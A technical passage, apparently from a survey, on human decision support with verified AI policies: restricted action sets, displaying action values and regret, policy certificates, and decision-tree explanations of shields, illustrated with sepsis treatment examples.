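A neural network trained on 150,000 simulated games rated each burning tile by its estimate of how much forest putting out that tile would save. The software rescaled the ratings so that the best tile had 1 and the worst 0, then let the player choose any tile rated within ε of the best and faded the others on the screen. With ratings of 1, 0.93, 0.85 and 0, for example, an ε of 0.1 leaves the first two. With ε = 1 the player could choose any burning tile, and with ε = 0 the network in effect determined every move. Straitouri and colleagues collected 400 games for each of many values of ε.

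At the best value, players did 29.65% better than people who chose freely and 2.31% better than the network alone, measured essentially by the number of tiles that catch fire. These figures imply that the network alone lost about 28% less forest than people who chose freely, so most of the players' improvement would have come from letting the network play. If the network lost 40 tiles in a typical game, the players' choices would have saved a little less than one more.

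That contribution is still interesting, because players who were much worse than the network improved its performance. The difference was statistically significant for values of ε between 0.08 and 0.12. Straitouri and colleagues chose the best value of ε using the same games in which they measured the gain, which tends to exaggerate it. This hardly affects the 30% but could account for some of the 2%. But several neighbouring values also beat the network, so the result does not depend on a single value.

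Nobody had verified the network. Its ratings were estimates, and no proof limited how much forest a player could lose by choosing the worst permitted tile. Straitouri and colleagues argue that, with the best ε, their method cannot do worse on average than the person or the network alone, because those are the special cases ε = 1 and ε = 0. Someone must still find that ε, and the argument covers only the average over many games. A certificate for a treatment set, by contrast, covers the worst case for each patient within the model.

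To find a good ε in as few games as possible, Straitouri and colleagues developed a bandit algorithm, a method for finding the best of several options by trying them. It splits the range from 0 to 1 in half, and people play a few games with ε set to the midpoint of each half. The algorithm discards any interval whose average result is too far below the best, then splits the remaining intervals in half. It repeats this with more games per interval and a stricter margin until it has used up its allotted games.

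Discarding a whole interval after testing one point makes sense only if similar values of ε give similar results. A tiny change in ε can suddenly add a tile to many sets, so the software adds a small random bonus to the ratings of all tiles except the best, which makes the probability of each set change gradually. Straitouri and colleagues prove that the average result then changes gradually too. In practice they assumed a much smoother curve than the proof guarantees, so the evidence that the algorithm works in the game comes from tests on replays of recorded games. In those tests, the algorithm came closer to the best value than the same number of trials spread evenly over the range.

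One run used a budget of 30,000 games. A hospital could not tune a set of treatments this way, since some patients would receive treatments from sets that are too wide. But every non-empty selection from a verified set is also verified, because removing options cannot make the worst choice worse. The hospital could compute the verified set first and adjust ε only within it. Patients would then always have the guaranteed survival probability, even while ε was poorly tuned. None of these studies combined verification with tuning in this way.

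The players also had no information that the network lacked, so their contribution must have come from judging the same information differently. The experiment therefore did not test the main argument for letting a doctor choose, which is that the doctor has additional information. A doctor who knows relevant facts that the network lacks might add considerably more than 2%. The experiment also used only one toy task, as Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge.

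### Strict and lenient sets

The game did not let players choose a faded tile. Earlier experiments with image classification compared this strict rule with a more lenient one. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) asked 2,751 people to sort 1,200 images into 16 categories, such as animals and vehicles. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for a neural network.

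For each image, software used the network and a method called conformal prediction to select a set of likely categories. The method takes images with known categories, here 120, and records the probability the network gave to each image's true category. It then sets a cutoff that, say, 90% of these probabilities exceed. For a new image, the set contains every category whose probability is above the cutoff. If new images come from the same source as the 120, the set will contain the true category about 90% of the time. This statistical guarantee has been proved, and it holds without any proof about the network itself.

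Some participants had to choose from the set, while others could also select "Other" and name any category. Those restricted to the set were more accurate across all the set sizes that worked reasonably well, even though the others could correct the network when it was wrong. People also did better with smaller sets, as long as the true category was among the options and the image was not very easy.

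*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) gives the reason. With the lenient version, people found the right answer outside a wrong set consistently less often than they chose a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. These counts are not conclusive on their own, because people also make some of the second kind of mistake when they have to stay within the set. The direct comparison of accuracy is better evidence, and it supports the same conclusion.

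Sets can also help when they are only hints. In an experiment by Milani Fard and Pineau, people who received hints based on near-optimal sets did better at a web navigation task than both people without hints and the computer alone. Lenient sets may therefore still be useful, even though a strict set worked better for sorting images in the image study.

### When the best treatment is outside the set

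A strict set makes some errors unavoidable. If the set for an image lacks the true category, the participant will be wrong. In the treatment example, C's best-case survival probability is 0.97, which A can never reach, but a doctor who recognises a patient for whom C is ideal is not allowed to give it. This can happen even if the model is right, because C fails only in the worst case. If the model is wrong, the set may exclude C without good reason. If later survival after C never actually falls below 0.5, for example, C's worst-case value is 0.85, the same as A's.

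Whether the hospital should let doctors choose actions outside the set depends on how often they would be right to do so. If a doctor gives C instead of A, survival is 0.97 when the doctor is right and 0.76 when the doctor is wrong. Suppose A would give this patient 0.88, the middle of its range. A correct departure then gains 0.09 and a mistaken one loses 0.12, so departures help on average only if more than 57% of them are correct. This threshold falls to 43% if A would give 0.85 and rises to 71% if A would give 0.91.

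Participants in the image study did not reach the corresponding figure for their task. However, they were not specialists and saw the same picture as the network, so their only reason to choose outside the set was usually a different impression of the picture. A doctor who knows that a patient is allergic to both A and B has a much better reason. The software could therefore permit other treatments when the doctor enters a fact that the model does not contain, such as an allergy or a patient's refusal, and otherwise request a second opinion. Such a rule would also fit the EU AI Act better than a set that nobody can override. Neither the image study nor the wildfire game tested this rule.

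A hospital would also find it harder than the researchers did to discover that its set is too narrow. In the image study, the researchers could look up the true category afterwards and count how often the set had missed it. When the software blocks C, nobody finds out how the patient would have done with it. Strict enforcement also means the hospital collects no new data on C, so its range stays wide and C stays excluded. Only other evidence, such as a randomized trial or records from hospitals that still use C, could change this.

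Enforcement does not prevent the opposite error, in which the set contains a treatment that should be excluded. If later survival after B were really 0.45, as in the first section, B would miss the threshold but still be in the set. The doctor's freedom to choose can protect patients in this case, because a doctor who has seen patients do badly on B can give A without breaking any rule.

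## Showing how the permitted actions compare

A doctor who may choose treatment A or B knows that both meet the specification, but not how they differ. The hospital can show figures beside each treatment, and the figures it chooses may determine which treatment the doctor gives.

Every figure starts from the value of an action. Here this is the probability of survival if the doctor takes the action now and someone follows a stated policy afterwards:

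Q(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

V(s′) is the value of the next state under that later policy. In the table, Q_P is the value under one choice of probabilities P within the ranges, and "min" and "max" over P are taken over all permitted probabilities. Here b denotes any treatment in the comparison.

| Figure | Formula | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value | min over P of Q_P(a) | 0.85 | 0.82 | A by 0.03 |
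| Value at the midpoints | Q_mid(a) | 0.88 | 0.90 | B by 0.02 |
| Range | from min to max over P of Q_P(a) | 0.85 to 0.91 | 0.82 to 0.98 | unclear |
| Optimality gap at the midpoints | max over b of Q_mid(b) − Q_mid(a) | 0.02 | 0 | B by 0.02 |
| Largest regret | max over P and b of [Q_P(b) − Q_P(a)] | 0.13 | 0.09 | B by 0.04 |
| Simple bound on the distance from the optimum | max over P and b of Q_P(b), minus min over P of Q_P(a) | 0.13 | 0.16 | A by 0.03 |

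All six rows come from the same ranges, but two favour A and three favour B. A designer who shows the doctor only one row therefore largely decides which action the doctor will choose.

The worst-case value and the range come from running the calculation in the first section twice, once with the least favorable probabilities allowed and once with the most favorable. The midpoint value is a best estimate only if the data support the midpoints. The two values subtracted to get an optimality gap must use the same probabilities and the same later policy. Comparing A's midpoint value with B's worst-case value would make A look 0.06 better only because B was treated more pessimistically.

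### Who makes the later decisions

When a model checker computes the best policy, it calculates each action's value as if every later decision will also be the best one. A screen with these values would show treatment E from the section on authority as 0.10 better than A, even where doctors omit E's second drug so often that A is the better choice.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) studied this in chess in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. A move that is best for a perfect player can lead to a position that an ordinary player will mishandle, so they replaced V in the formula with the expected result when the human plays on, estimated with a neural network trained on 256 million positions from online games. In a study with 20 players and 600 games, interventions based on this value significantly improved the results of low- and mid-skill players. For high-skill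 players, they did as well as interventions based on Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. Neither the network nor Stockfish had a certificate. The study tested the moves that each value selected, so it is evidence about which value to compute, not about how well people read such values.

With a verified set, an action's value depends on which permitted actions the doctors choose later. In the earlier two-day example, a half dose on the first day is worth 0.84 if a full dose follows and 0.77 if another half dose follows. The designer can calculate the value by assuming the worst permitted later choice, which gives a guarantee, or the doctors' usual choices, which gives a forecast. The designer has to state on the screen which assumption was used.

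### Regret

The regret of a choice is how much better the best alternative would have been, given the true probabilities. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) look for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. They prefer this to maximizing the worst-case outcome, which often produces policies that are too cautious in most possible situations.

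A's maximum regret is 0.98 − 0.85 = 0.13, which occurs when A is at its worst and B is at its best. B's maximum regret is 0.91 − 0.82 = 0.09, which occurs in the opposite case. B is therefore the better choice under the regret criterion. This result depends on two assumptions that a doctor cannot see from the number alone.

One assumption is that the uncertainties about A and B are independent. If instead a single unmeasured trait determines later survival after both treatments, survival is either at the bottom of its range for both or at the top for both. B is then 0.03 worse than A at the bottom and 0.07 better at the top, so the largest regret falls to 0.07 for A and 0.03 for B. B is still the choice under the criterion, but the figures on the screen would be about two or three times too high. Rigter and colleagues prove that their method is exact for independent uncertainties and overestimates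 regret for dependent ones, where an exact answer is intractable. To reduce the error, they let the imagined opponent change the probabilities only every n steps. A larger n is more accurate but takes longer to compute.

The other assumption is that the comparison includes only A and B. If it also includes C, which could reach 0.97, the regret of B rises to 0.97 − 0.82 = 0.15, while that of A stays at 0.13. The criterion now favours A because of a treatment that is not permitted. At the bedside, the comparison should therefore cover only the permitted treatments. A committee reviewing the threshold has a reason to include C, to see what might be lost by excluding it.

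Over several steps, the gaps accumulate. Rigter and colleagues prove an equation for this, which for survival probabilities reads

regret(s, π) = gap(s, π(s)) + Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · regret(s′, π)

In the two-day example, the best plan is a full dose on both days, with a value of about 0.90. A half dose on the first day has a gap of about 0.067. A half dose on the second day has a gap of 0.07, but only 88% of patients are still alive by then, so it adds about 0.062. The total loss is about 0.13, which lowers the value from 0.90 to 0.77 when both doses are halved. A doctor who sees only the current day's gap sees about half of this loss.

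### Separate objectives and trade-offs

All these figures concern survival alone. If a policy pursues several objectives, software can compute a value for each and combine them with weights k:

Q(s, a) = Σ kᵢ · Qᵢ(s, a)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of patients given A and 12% of patients given B suffer permanent kidney damage. At the midpoints, B saves two more patients in every hundred and damages the kidneys of seven more. B is better only for someone who considers a death more than 3.5 times as bad as permanent kidney damage. The screen can show both differences, and the patient and doctor can decide how much worse a death is than kidney damage.

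The separate values must all come from the same policy. As the bounds for ICU-Sepsis showed, the best achievable value for each outcome may come from a different policy, so a row of these values can describe results that no single policy achieves. Worst-case values have a similar problem, because the probabilities that are worst for survival may not be worst for the kidneys.

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents a way to explain such trade-offs by showing what the planner gave up. In its example, a robot must cross a building while limiting travel time, expected collisions and intrusions into private areas. After the robot has chosen a route, the software looks for up to three alternatives, each of which improves one objective. All of them are on the Pareto front, meaning that no other route is better than them on one objective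 without being worse on another. The robot then explains, for example, that another route would take five minutes less but add 0.4 expected collisions, and that the time saved was not worth the added collisions.

To find an alternative, the software solves an optimization problem with an unknown x(s, a) for each state and action, the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s. It minimizes the weighted cost of the route, Σ x(s, a) · C(s, a), with the weight of the objective to be improved set close to zero. A constraint takes over the role of that weight:

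Σ x(s, a) · costᵢ(s, a) ≤ θᵢ

Here costᵢ is the cost for that objective, such as minutes, and θᵢ is a target below the original route's total. Further constraints make the robot leave each intermediate state as often as it enters it, and yes-or-no variables force a single action per state, so the result can be drawn as a route on a map. A target only slightly below the original total tends to produce a nearly identical route, which explains little. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore suggest a lower target, which the alternative may miss at a penalty as long as it still improves on the original.

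An Amazon Mechanical Turk study tested the explanations with a planner that had not been formally verified. Each participant received a price list, such as $1 per second of travel time, and judged whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. For half of the routes, the robot had planned with different priorities, so the right answer was no. Everyone saw the route and its three totals, and the treatment group also saw the alternatives. Of 106 participants, 7 failed a comprehension check, leaving 49 in the control group and 50 in the treatment group, who made three judgements each.

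With explanations, the odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high as without them (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). Confidence rose by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4, an effect size of 0.43. A combined score, which rewarded confidence in correct answers and penalized it in wrong ones, rose by 1.72 on a scale from −4 to 4, an effect size of 0.62.

The factor of 3.8 applies to the odds of a correct answer, not the probability. For a typical participant and question, the fitted model implies the following rates of correct answers.

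| The robot's priorities | Without alternatives | With alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Match the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Differ from the participant's | 44% | 75% |

When people were not shown alternatives, they did slightly worse than a coin toss at noticing that the robot was pursuing the wrong goal, and they were just as confident as when its goal was right. Showing the alternatives helped a great deal, but about a quarter of the answers were still wrong.

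The task was also easier than a doctor's. Participants had exact prices and a calculator, so they could add up the cost of each alternative and answer no if one was cheaper, whereas few patients could put a price on dialysis. The result supports showing concrete alternatives to people who know what they want, but it doesn't establish whether alternatives help people who are still working that out.

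Two other studies tested bars that split each action's value by objective. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), people who saw the bars understood the agent significantly better than people who did not. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), the bars helped people in both environments tested to judge which objectives an agent preferred. Both studies measured how well people understood an agent's priorities, not how well they chose between actions.

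### Bounding a policy that is still learning

The figures so far assume that the policy and the ranges stay fixed. A policy that learns from each patient changes, and it can get worse while it tries unfamiliar treatments. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a learning algorithm report two things before each episode (in medicine, this would be one patient's course of treatment). These are an interval for the policy's expected result and a limit on how far that result can be below the best possible one.

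Unlike the certificates in earlier sections, these policy certificates hold with a chosen probability 1 − δ, such as 95%, because the algorithm has to estimate the transition probabilities as it goes. That probability covers all episodes together.

For each state and action, the algorithm keeps an estimate and a margin of error that shrinks as observations accumulate. It works backwards from the last step and computes two values, an optimistic one that adds the margin at every step and a pessimistic one that subtracts it. The best policy cannot exceed the optimistic value, and the current policy cannot fall below the pessimistic one. Therefore

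best value − current policy's value ≤ optimistic value − pessimistic value

If the optimistic value is 0.93 and the pessimistic value 0.84, the policy is at most 0.09 below the best.

An algorithm could always be right by reporting huge intervals, so Dann and colleagues also prove a limit on how many episodes can have a certificate above a given size ε. With S states, A actions and H steps, and leaving out constants and logarithms, this limit is

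S·A·H²/ε² + S²·A·H³/ε

For a model the size of ICU-Sepsis, with 717 states, 25 actions, ten steps and ε = 0.05, this worst-case limit is more than 250 billion patients. The algorithm may need far fewer, but a hospital could not use such a guarantee for planning.

The certificates may be more useful as an alarm. Dann and colleagues simulated a small problem with 10 states and changed the mix of cases after two million episodes. The policy suddenly did worse, and the certificates rose with the true gap, which the algorithm could not observe. The correlation was 0.94. In medicine, a large certificate could prompt a doctor to take over when a patient is unusual and the algorithm has little experience of such cases. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests putting a policy into use only once its certificate is below a set tolerance. Dann and colleagues did not test whether people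 would respond sensibly to such numbers. The certificates also cover only the average result, so an individual patient can still die under a policy with an excellent certificate.

For a fixed policy in a known model, the distance from the optimum can be calculated with two runs of a model checker. Gross's sepsis policy reached the maximum of 0.8751, so its distance was zero. When values are known only as ranges, subtracting the policy's worst case from the highest value any policy could reach gives a valid but often loose bound. For B, the bound is 0.98 − 0.82 = 0.16, although its largest regret is only 0.09, because the subtraction compares B's worst case with its own best case. This bound can show that a policy is good enough, but it is a poor way to compare treatments.

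### How people respond to action values

Raw action values seem to help people little. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) asked 81 people to predict which way an unverified agent would walk around a wall. One group read, for example, that going up had an average value of 9.84 and going down 9.66. In this group, 67% got both predictions right, compared with 55% of those given no explanation and 86% of those told which dangers or goals lay along each path. With about 20 people per group, only the difference between 86% and 55% was significant. Of the people shown values, 38% described them as not useful.

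A value of 9.84 has no unit, so nobody could tell whether a lead of 0.18 was large. A survival probability is easier to interpret, and doctors might do better with one. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) also used values to explain choices. The software computed the expected remaining distance for each move, such as 5.7 squares if the robot went east and 9.7 if it went south. It then stated that the robot went east because this led to the shortest route. The 100 participants reported better understanding and more trust than when they read only what the robot did, but the study did not test whether they could spot a bad route.

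Chen and colleagues also tried explaining only critical states, where the best and worst actions differ by more than a set amount. This saved reading time but reduced understanding and trust. On a ward, such a filter could also hide states where the choice may matter. With a cutoff of 0.05 applied to the midpoints, the choice between A and B would not count as critical, although B could be 0.13 better or 0.09 worse than A.

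The most relevant evidence on doctors comes from *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the decisions of 228 critical care physicians on difficult sepsis cases. An unverified model ranked twelve combinations of fluids and vasopressors by estimated mortality. Physicians saw the top-ranked treatment, the two or three best as options to consider, or the one to three worst as options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible decision beforehand.

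| What the physicians saw | Optimal decisions | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | – |

No advice format differed significantly from having no advice. Showing a single recommendation was significantly better than showing options to avoid, but not significantly better than showing options to consider. Physicians given a poor single recommendation often chose a neighbouring dose, which was much more likely to be optimal than a dose further away. One physician found it frustrating to get "opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

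This counts against the assumption that a list of good options always leads to better decisions than one recommendation. It doesn't settle the case of A and B, because the model's lists were often wrong, whereas a verified set at least meets its specification in the model. Players in the wildfire study by Straitouri and colleagues improved with a set that showed no values. No one seems to have tested what people choose when shown certified worst-case values or regrets, so the advice below on designing such displays rests mostly on arithmetic.

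### False precision

The data often can't distinguish between two actions, though a screen that shows 0.90 for B and 0.88 for A implies otherwise. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) found that adding doctors' actions to a model of sepsis did not significantly improve its predictions of how the illness would progress. The paper's preliminary explanation is that doctors treat similar patients too similarly for the records to show what a different treatment would do. A model built from such records will still produce a precise-looking value for every action.

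Checking a whole policy against old records has its own weakness, because nobody treated those patients with the policy. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes the usual workaround, which averages past outcomes and gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have. If doctors agreed with the policy at each step with probability 0.5, independently, only about one in a thousand ten-step courses of treatment would match it throughout. A good average can also hide worse results for some patients. By this method, the model in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues did better than the original doctors across 6,928 patients. But its advantage shrank significantly, and may have reversed, for patients whose reasonable treatments varied widely, and doctors are most likely to look at the figures for these patients.

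Designers can show the range of the difference instead of two separate values, for example that B is between 9 percentage points worse and 13 points better than A. The two ends of this range are the largest regrets of B and A respectively, so regret doesn't have to be shown separately. When the range includes zero, designers can leave the treatments unranked. They can also show the break-even point. If A's value is at its midpoint, the two treatments are equally good when later survival after B is 0.70. A doctor may well have an opinion on whether a particular patient would do better than 0.70, but is unlikely to have one on whether 0.90 is really more than 0.88.

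A lower bound must be rounded down, because 0.796 displayed as 0.80 would appear to meet a threshold of 0.80. The ranges must also all hold at once. If each of the three ranges for later survival has a confidence level of 95%, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 15%. Raising each level to about 98.3% keeps that chance to at most 5%, but widens the ranges. A model with thousands of ranges needs a much higher confidence level for each.

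### Values that rest on the wrong objective

An action value can be precise and correct but still measure the wrong thing. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) compared policies trained on outcomes such as death with one whose objective came from preferences in clinical notes. Departures from either kind of policy had about the same association with mortality, but the outcome-based policies treated patients more aggressively. Action values from an outcome-based policy could therefore rank the more aggressive treatment first without a clear survival benefit. These are associations in old records, and doctors' unrecorded reasons for treatment may distort them, as *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out.

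At a minimum, a designer can name the objective beside the number, as in "survival only, kidney damage not counted". Separate values for each objective tell the doctor more, because they show that B does better on one and worse on another. The software could also let the doctor change the weights and show when the ranking changes. The exact weight does not matter if A stays ahead under any weight the patient might plausibly choose.

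In the robot study, participants who saw only the totals failed to notice a wrong objective slightly more than half the time, which suggests adding concrete alternatives as well. But these alternatives can only show tradeoffs between objectives in the model.

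## Explaining the policy and its restrictions

The figures beside A and B help a doctor choose between them. They don't show how the policy treats patients in general, why it rules out C, or which of a patient's readings led to the advice. Each of these needs a different kind of explanation.

An explanation is faithful if it contains nothing false about the policy, brief if it has few parts, and useful if it helps people do something better, such as predict the next recommendation or catch a mistake. An explanation can have one of these qualities and lack another. A printout of a policy for ICU-Sepsis, with 717 rows, each with 47 readings and a dose, would be faithful but of no use to a doctor. "Give fluids when blood pressure is low" is brief and might help a student, but it would probably be wrong for many rows. Computer scientists who explain verified policies have mostly measured brevity,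 because software can count the parts of an explanation without recruiting anyone.

### What the policy does in general

A decision tree can show a whole policy at once. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier et al., 2021) presents software that builds such a tree from the table of states and actions that a model checker produces. The software starts with all the states in one group. If they share an action, it creates a leaf with that action. Otherwise it picks a question, such as whether blood pressure is below 65, divides the states by the answer and repeats the procedure for each group.

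A good question leaves each group as uniform as possible. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the group's states that have action i. A group divided evenly between A and B has an entropy of 1, a group with three A's for every B has about 0.81, and a group with only one action has 0. In ordinary machine learning, the program stops before the groups are completely uniform, so that the tree works better on new cases. Ashok and colleagues let it continue until every state has a correct action. Finding the smallest tree is NP-complete, so the software builds a reasonably small one instead.

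The main example is a cruise control that must never hit the car in front and should preferably stay close to it. In many states the safe policy permits several actions, such as braking or keeping the same speed.

| Form of the policy | Size | Actions it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Table | about 300,000 lines | All permitted actions |
| Tree from standard methods | 987 nodes | All permitted actions |
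| Tree with one permitted action per state | 3 nodes | Only slowing down to the minimum speed |
| Tree with questions based on physics | 11 nodes | All permitted actions |

The tree with 3 nodes is safe and very easy to understand, but it does nothing to make the car keep up with the traffic. It is so small because the software could reduce each set of permitted actions to a single action. On a ward, the same reduction would turn the choice between A and B into an instruction to give A.

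The tree with 11 nodes keeps every permitted action because its questions are better. The user can enter a template such as

d + (v_own − v_front) · c₀ > c₁

where d is the distance between the cars, the v's are their speeds, and the software looks for suitable constants. With c₀ = −2 and c₁ = 10, in metres and seconds, the question is whether the gap will still exceed 10 metres after two seconds at the present speeds. Ashok and colleagues report that this tree was clear enough to reveal a bug in the original model. So it was useful to its makers, who also knew the equations of motion. Someone who doesn't know them might find five questions about single measurements easier than one formula, so the number of nodes is only a rough guide to difficulty.

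Some policies don't compress well into decision trees. With one safe action per state, a traffic model with 16.6 million states needed only 97 nodes, whereas a model of a truck with a trailer needed 31,499 nodes for 1.4 million states. In the extreme case where every state has a different action, the tree has about twice as many nodes as the table has rows.

Trees can also contain the same questions more than once. If patients with high and low lactate both go on to the same three questions about their kidneys, a tree contains those questions twice. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025) introduced predicate decision diagrams, which contain them once, with arrows from both places. These diagrams are based on binary decision diagrams, an older format that also merges repeated parts but breaks every number into binary digits.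 Checking whether a temperature is at most 19 takes at least five yes-or-no questions about digits in the older format, but a single question in a predicate decision diagram.

Merging requires the questions to come in the same order on every path, which can create impossible branches. For example, a diagram might ask whether the temperature is above 20 after an earlier answer has established that it is at most 19. The software removes these branches. On average, the resulting diagrams were 77% smaller than binary diagrams, compared with 73% for trees, and in half the cases they were no larger than the tree. This small gain over trees is unlikely to matter much to readers, and Chakraborty and colleagues measured only size.

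A policy with memory is harder to explain, because its action depends on what happened earlier. In *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) describe a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze and sees only which neighbouring squares are open. Several squares look the same, so the mouse must remember something about its route. The policy has a few modes, and in each mode the mouse behaves as if it had no memory. Azeem and colleagues draw one decision tree for the actions in each mode and others for when to switch modes. Together, the trees match the original policy exactly.

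The researchers then considered whether they understood the policies in several case studies. They could easily read off a complete set of rules in English, but the rules did not amount to an intuitive explanation. In one case the rules told the agent to go south, then at some point east, then north, then west, and a person had to work out that it was going in circles, which had not been possible from the original tables. This is the researchers' own impression, since there were no outside participants, but the rules are a good example of a faithful, readable explanation that still leaves work for the reader. Siu and colleagues' experiment, in which decision trees did not help people check specifications, also suggests that the format alone is not enough.

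### Accepting a small loss for a smaller tree

Much of a large tree may concern states that hardly affect the outcome. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) extends the software to let it leave these states out. The user sets a tolerance ε, and the program searches for a small tree whose value from the starting state is within ε of the best possible.

In one example, a robot on a hillside must reach a place in need of repair without hitting obstacles. Each move has a 10% chance of making the robot slide south instead. The tree for an optimal policy has 33 nodes. Removing states that make no difference reduces it to 21 without any loss. With a tolerance of 0.001, only five nodes remain, and the robot follows a simple route up to the top edge, right to the side, then down. This makes it slightly more likely to slide into an obstacle, but lowers the probability of success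 by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

The program can ignore a state for any of these reasons:

- The policy never reaches it.
- All the actions there are equally good.
- Every choice leads to the same later state.
- The best and worst possible behaviour from there on differ by no more than ε.

After building the tree, the program tries to shorten it further. It replaces the last question on a branch with a single action and has Storm compute the new value. It tries this for every such question, keeps the replacement that worsens the value least, and repeats this until any further replacement would exceed the tolerance.

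Kinská and colleagues consider a tree explainable if it has at most 15 nodes. They tried twelve settings of the software on 38 benchmark problems and kept the smallest tree each time. This gave explainable trees for 15 problems with no tolerance, 28 with a tolerance of one in a million and 30 with a tolerance of 0.01. At 0.01, 18 of the trees had a single node, so the policy takes the same action whenever it is available and otherwise picks one at random.

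Some of these successes owe more to the problems than to the method. For a protocol that lets five processes share a resource, the older software produced 171,373 nodes and the new software produced one, because every choice in that model led to success with probability 1. Treatment choices matter far more in ICU-Sepsis, so its tree would probably shrink much less.

The tolerance also limits only the average loss over all cases. Suppose a rare complication affects 2% of patients, and a shorter tree gives them a treatment that lowers their probability of survival from 0.80 to 0.30. Overall survival falls by 0.02 · 0.50 = 0.01, so a tolerance of 0.01 would allow the shorter tree. Pruning tends to remove rules for rare cases like this first. In a benchmark where two stations share a cable, raising the tolerance to 0.01 shrank the tree from five nodes to three and removed the rule for handling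 collisions.

In the treatment example, a tolerance of 0.04 would remove the only decision. At the midpoints, the best treatment gives 0.90 and the worst 0.865, a difference of 0.035, so the program could choose among A, B and C at random, even though C fails the specification in the worst case. Random choice may be harmless in a communication protocol, but a hospital would have to switch off the steps that rely on it, which the software allows.

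### Whether a smaller policy keeps its certificate

A simplified tree is a different policy, so the original proof doesn't cover it, even if the two agree in almost every state. A tree could match a sepsis policy in 716 of 717 states and still make a mistake that affects every patient, if they all pass through the remaining state. Kinská and colleagues rebuilt an older method for comparison that learned mainly from frequently visited states. It sometimes produced trees that lost more than the tolerance allowed.

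The program by Kinská and colleagues runs Storm on the finished tree and tries again with fewer shortcuts if the loss is too large. The tree then has its own certified guarantee. If the original policy guarantees 0.85 and the tree loses at most 0.03, the tree guarantees 0.82 and still meets the threshold of 0.80. This works only if the program computes the loss with the same worst-case probabilities as the original guarantee. Their models use exact probabilities, so a hospital whose model gives probabilities as intervals would need a different final check.

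A tree that represents the policy exactly doesn't need a new proof, because the certificate depends only on which action the policy takes in each state, whether a table, a neural network or a tree supplies that action. Ashok and colleagues insist on exact trees for this reason. However, two common ways of making trees smaller can make them inexact.

One way to simplify a policy is to keep a single action where the original permits several. This is harmless if the specification only requires the policy to avoid something, but it can fail if the policy has to reach a goal. Suppose treatment gives a patient a 0.90 probability of survival, and waiting a day does not reduce it. Waiting and treating are then both worth 0.90 today, because a doctor who waits can treat the patient tomorrow. A tree that keeps only "wait" gives an optimal action every day, but the patient is never treated. Ashok and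 colleagues warn about this case and suggest that every permitted action should make progress towards the goal. A verified action set, as defined earlier, avoids this problem because its proof covers a user who makes the worst permitted choice every day.

A tree also gives an action for combinations of readings that the model doesn't contain, whereas a table has no row for them. Chakraborty and colleagues use this deliberately, letting the diagram give whatever answer makes it smallest for inputs that were not in the original table. The certificate remains valid for states in the model, but the screen should show the doctor when a patient's readings fall outside the model and the answer is therefore unproven.

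A hospital could avoid these difficulties by using the verified policy to give advice and the tree only as an illustration. Errors in the tree would then not directly affect the advice. But doctors who learn the tree may use it to treat patients when they have no time to look at the screen, so a tree that people will memorise should have its own certificate.

### Why an action is blocked

A doctor who tries to order C and finds it blocked wants to know the reason for that restriction. Sukkerd and colleagues' robot displayed alternatives to explain why it preferred one acceptable route to another. A shield, however, blocks C because C's risk is above the limit, without comparing it with other options.

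Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain shields with three levels of trees, so that users can stop as soon as they know enough. The trees use the action-value calculation from the previous section, applied to failure. An action's risk is the probability of violating the specification, eventually or within a set number of steps, if the safest available actions follow. The software sorts the states into four classes by comparing each action's risk with a threshold. Rieder and colleagues use exact probabilities, but the worst-case death risks from the treatment example show the classes equally well, here with a threshold of 0.20.

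| Class | Meaning | In the treatment example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action is within the threshold | "Survived" |
| Critical | Some actions are within it and others are not | Arrival: A (0.15) and B (0.18) pass, C (0.24) does not |
| Dangerous | Every action exceeds it, but nothing has gone wrong yet | Still ill after A (0.25), B (0.45) or C (0.80) |
| Unsafe | The specification is already violated | "Died" |

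The shield permits every action in safe states and only the actions within the threshold in critical ones. In dangerous states it permits the action with the lowest risk. Ward staff could misread these labels, because a patient who remains ill after A counts as "dangerous" even though A was the most cautious choice. This happens to 60% of the patients who receive A.

The first tree assigns the current state to one of the four classes. The second tree covers a group of similar critical or dangerous states and shows which actions the shield permits. If the user asks about a blocked action, the software also draws an execution tree, which shows what could happen if that action were taken.

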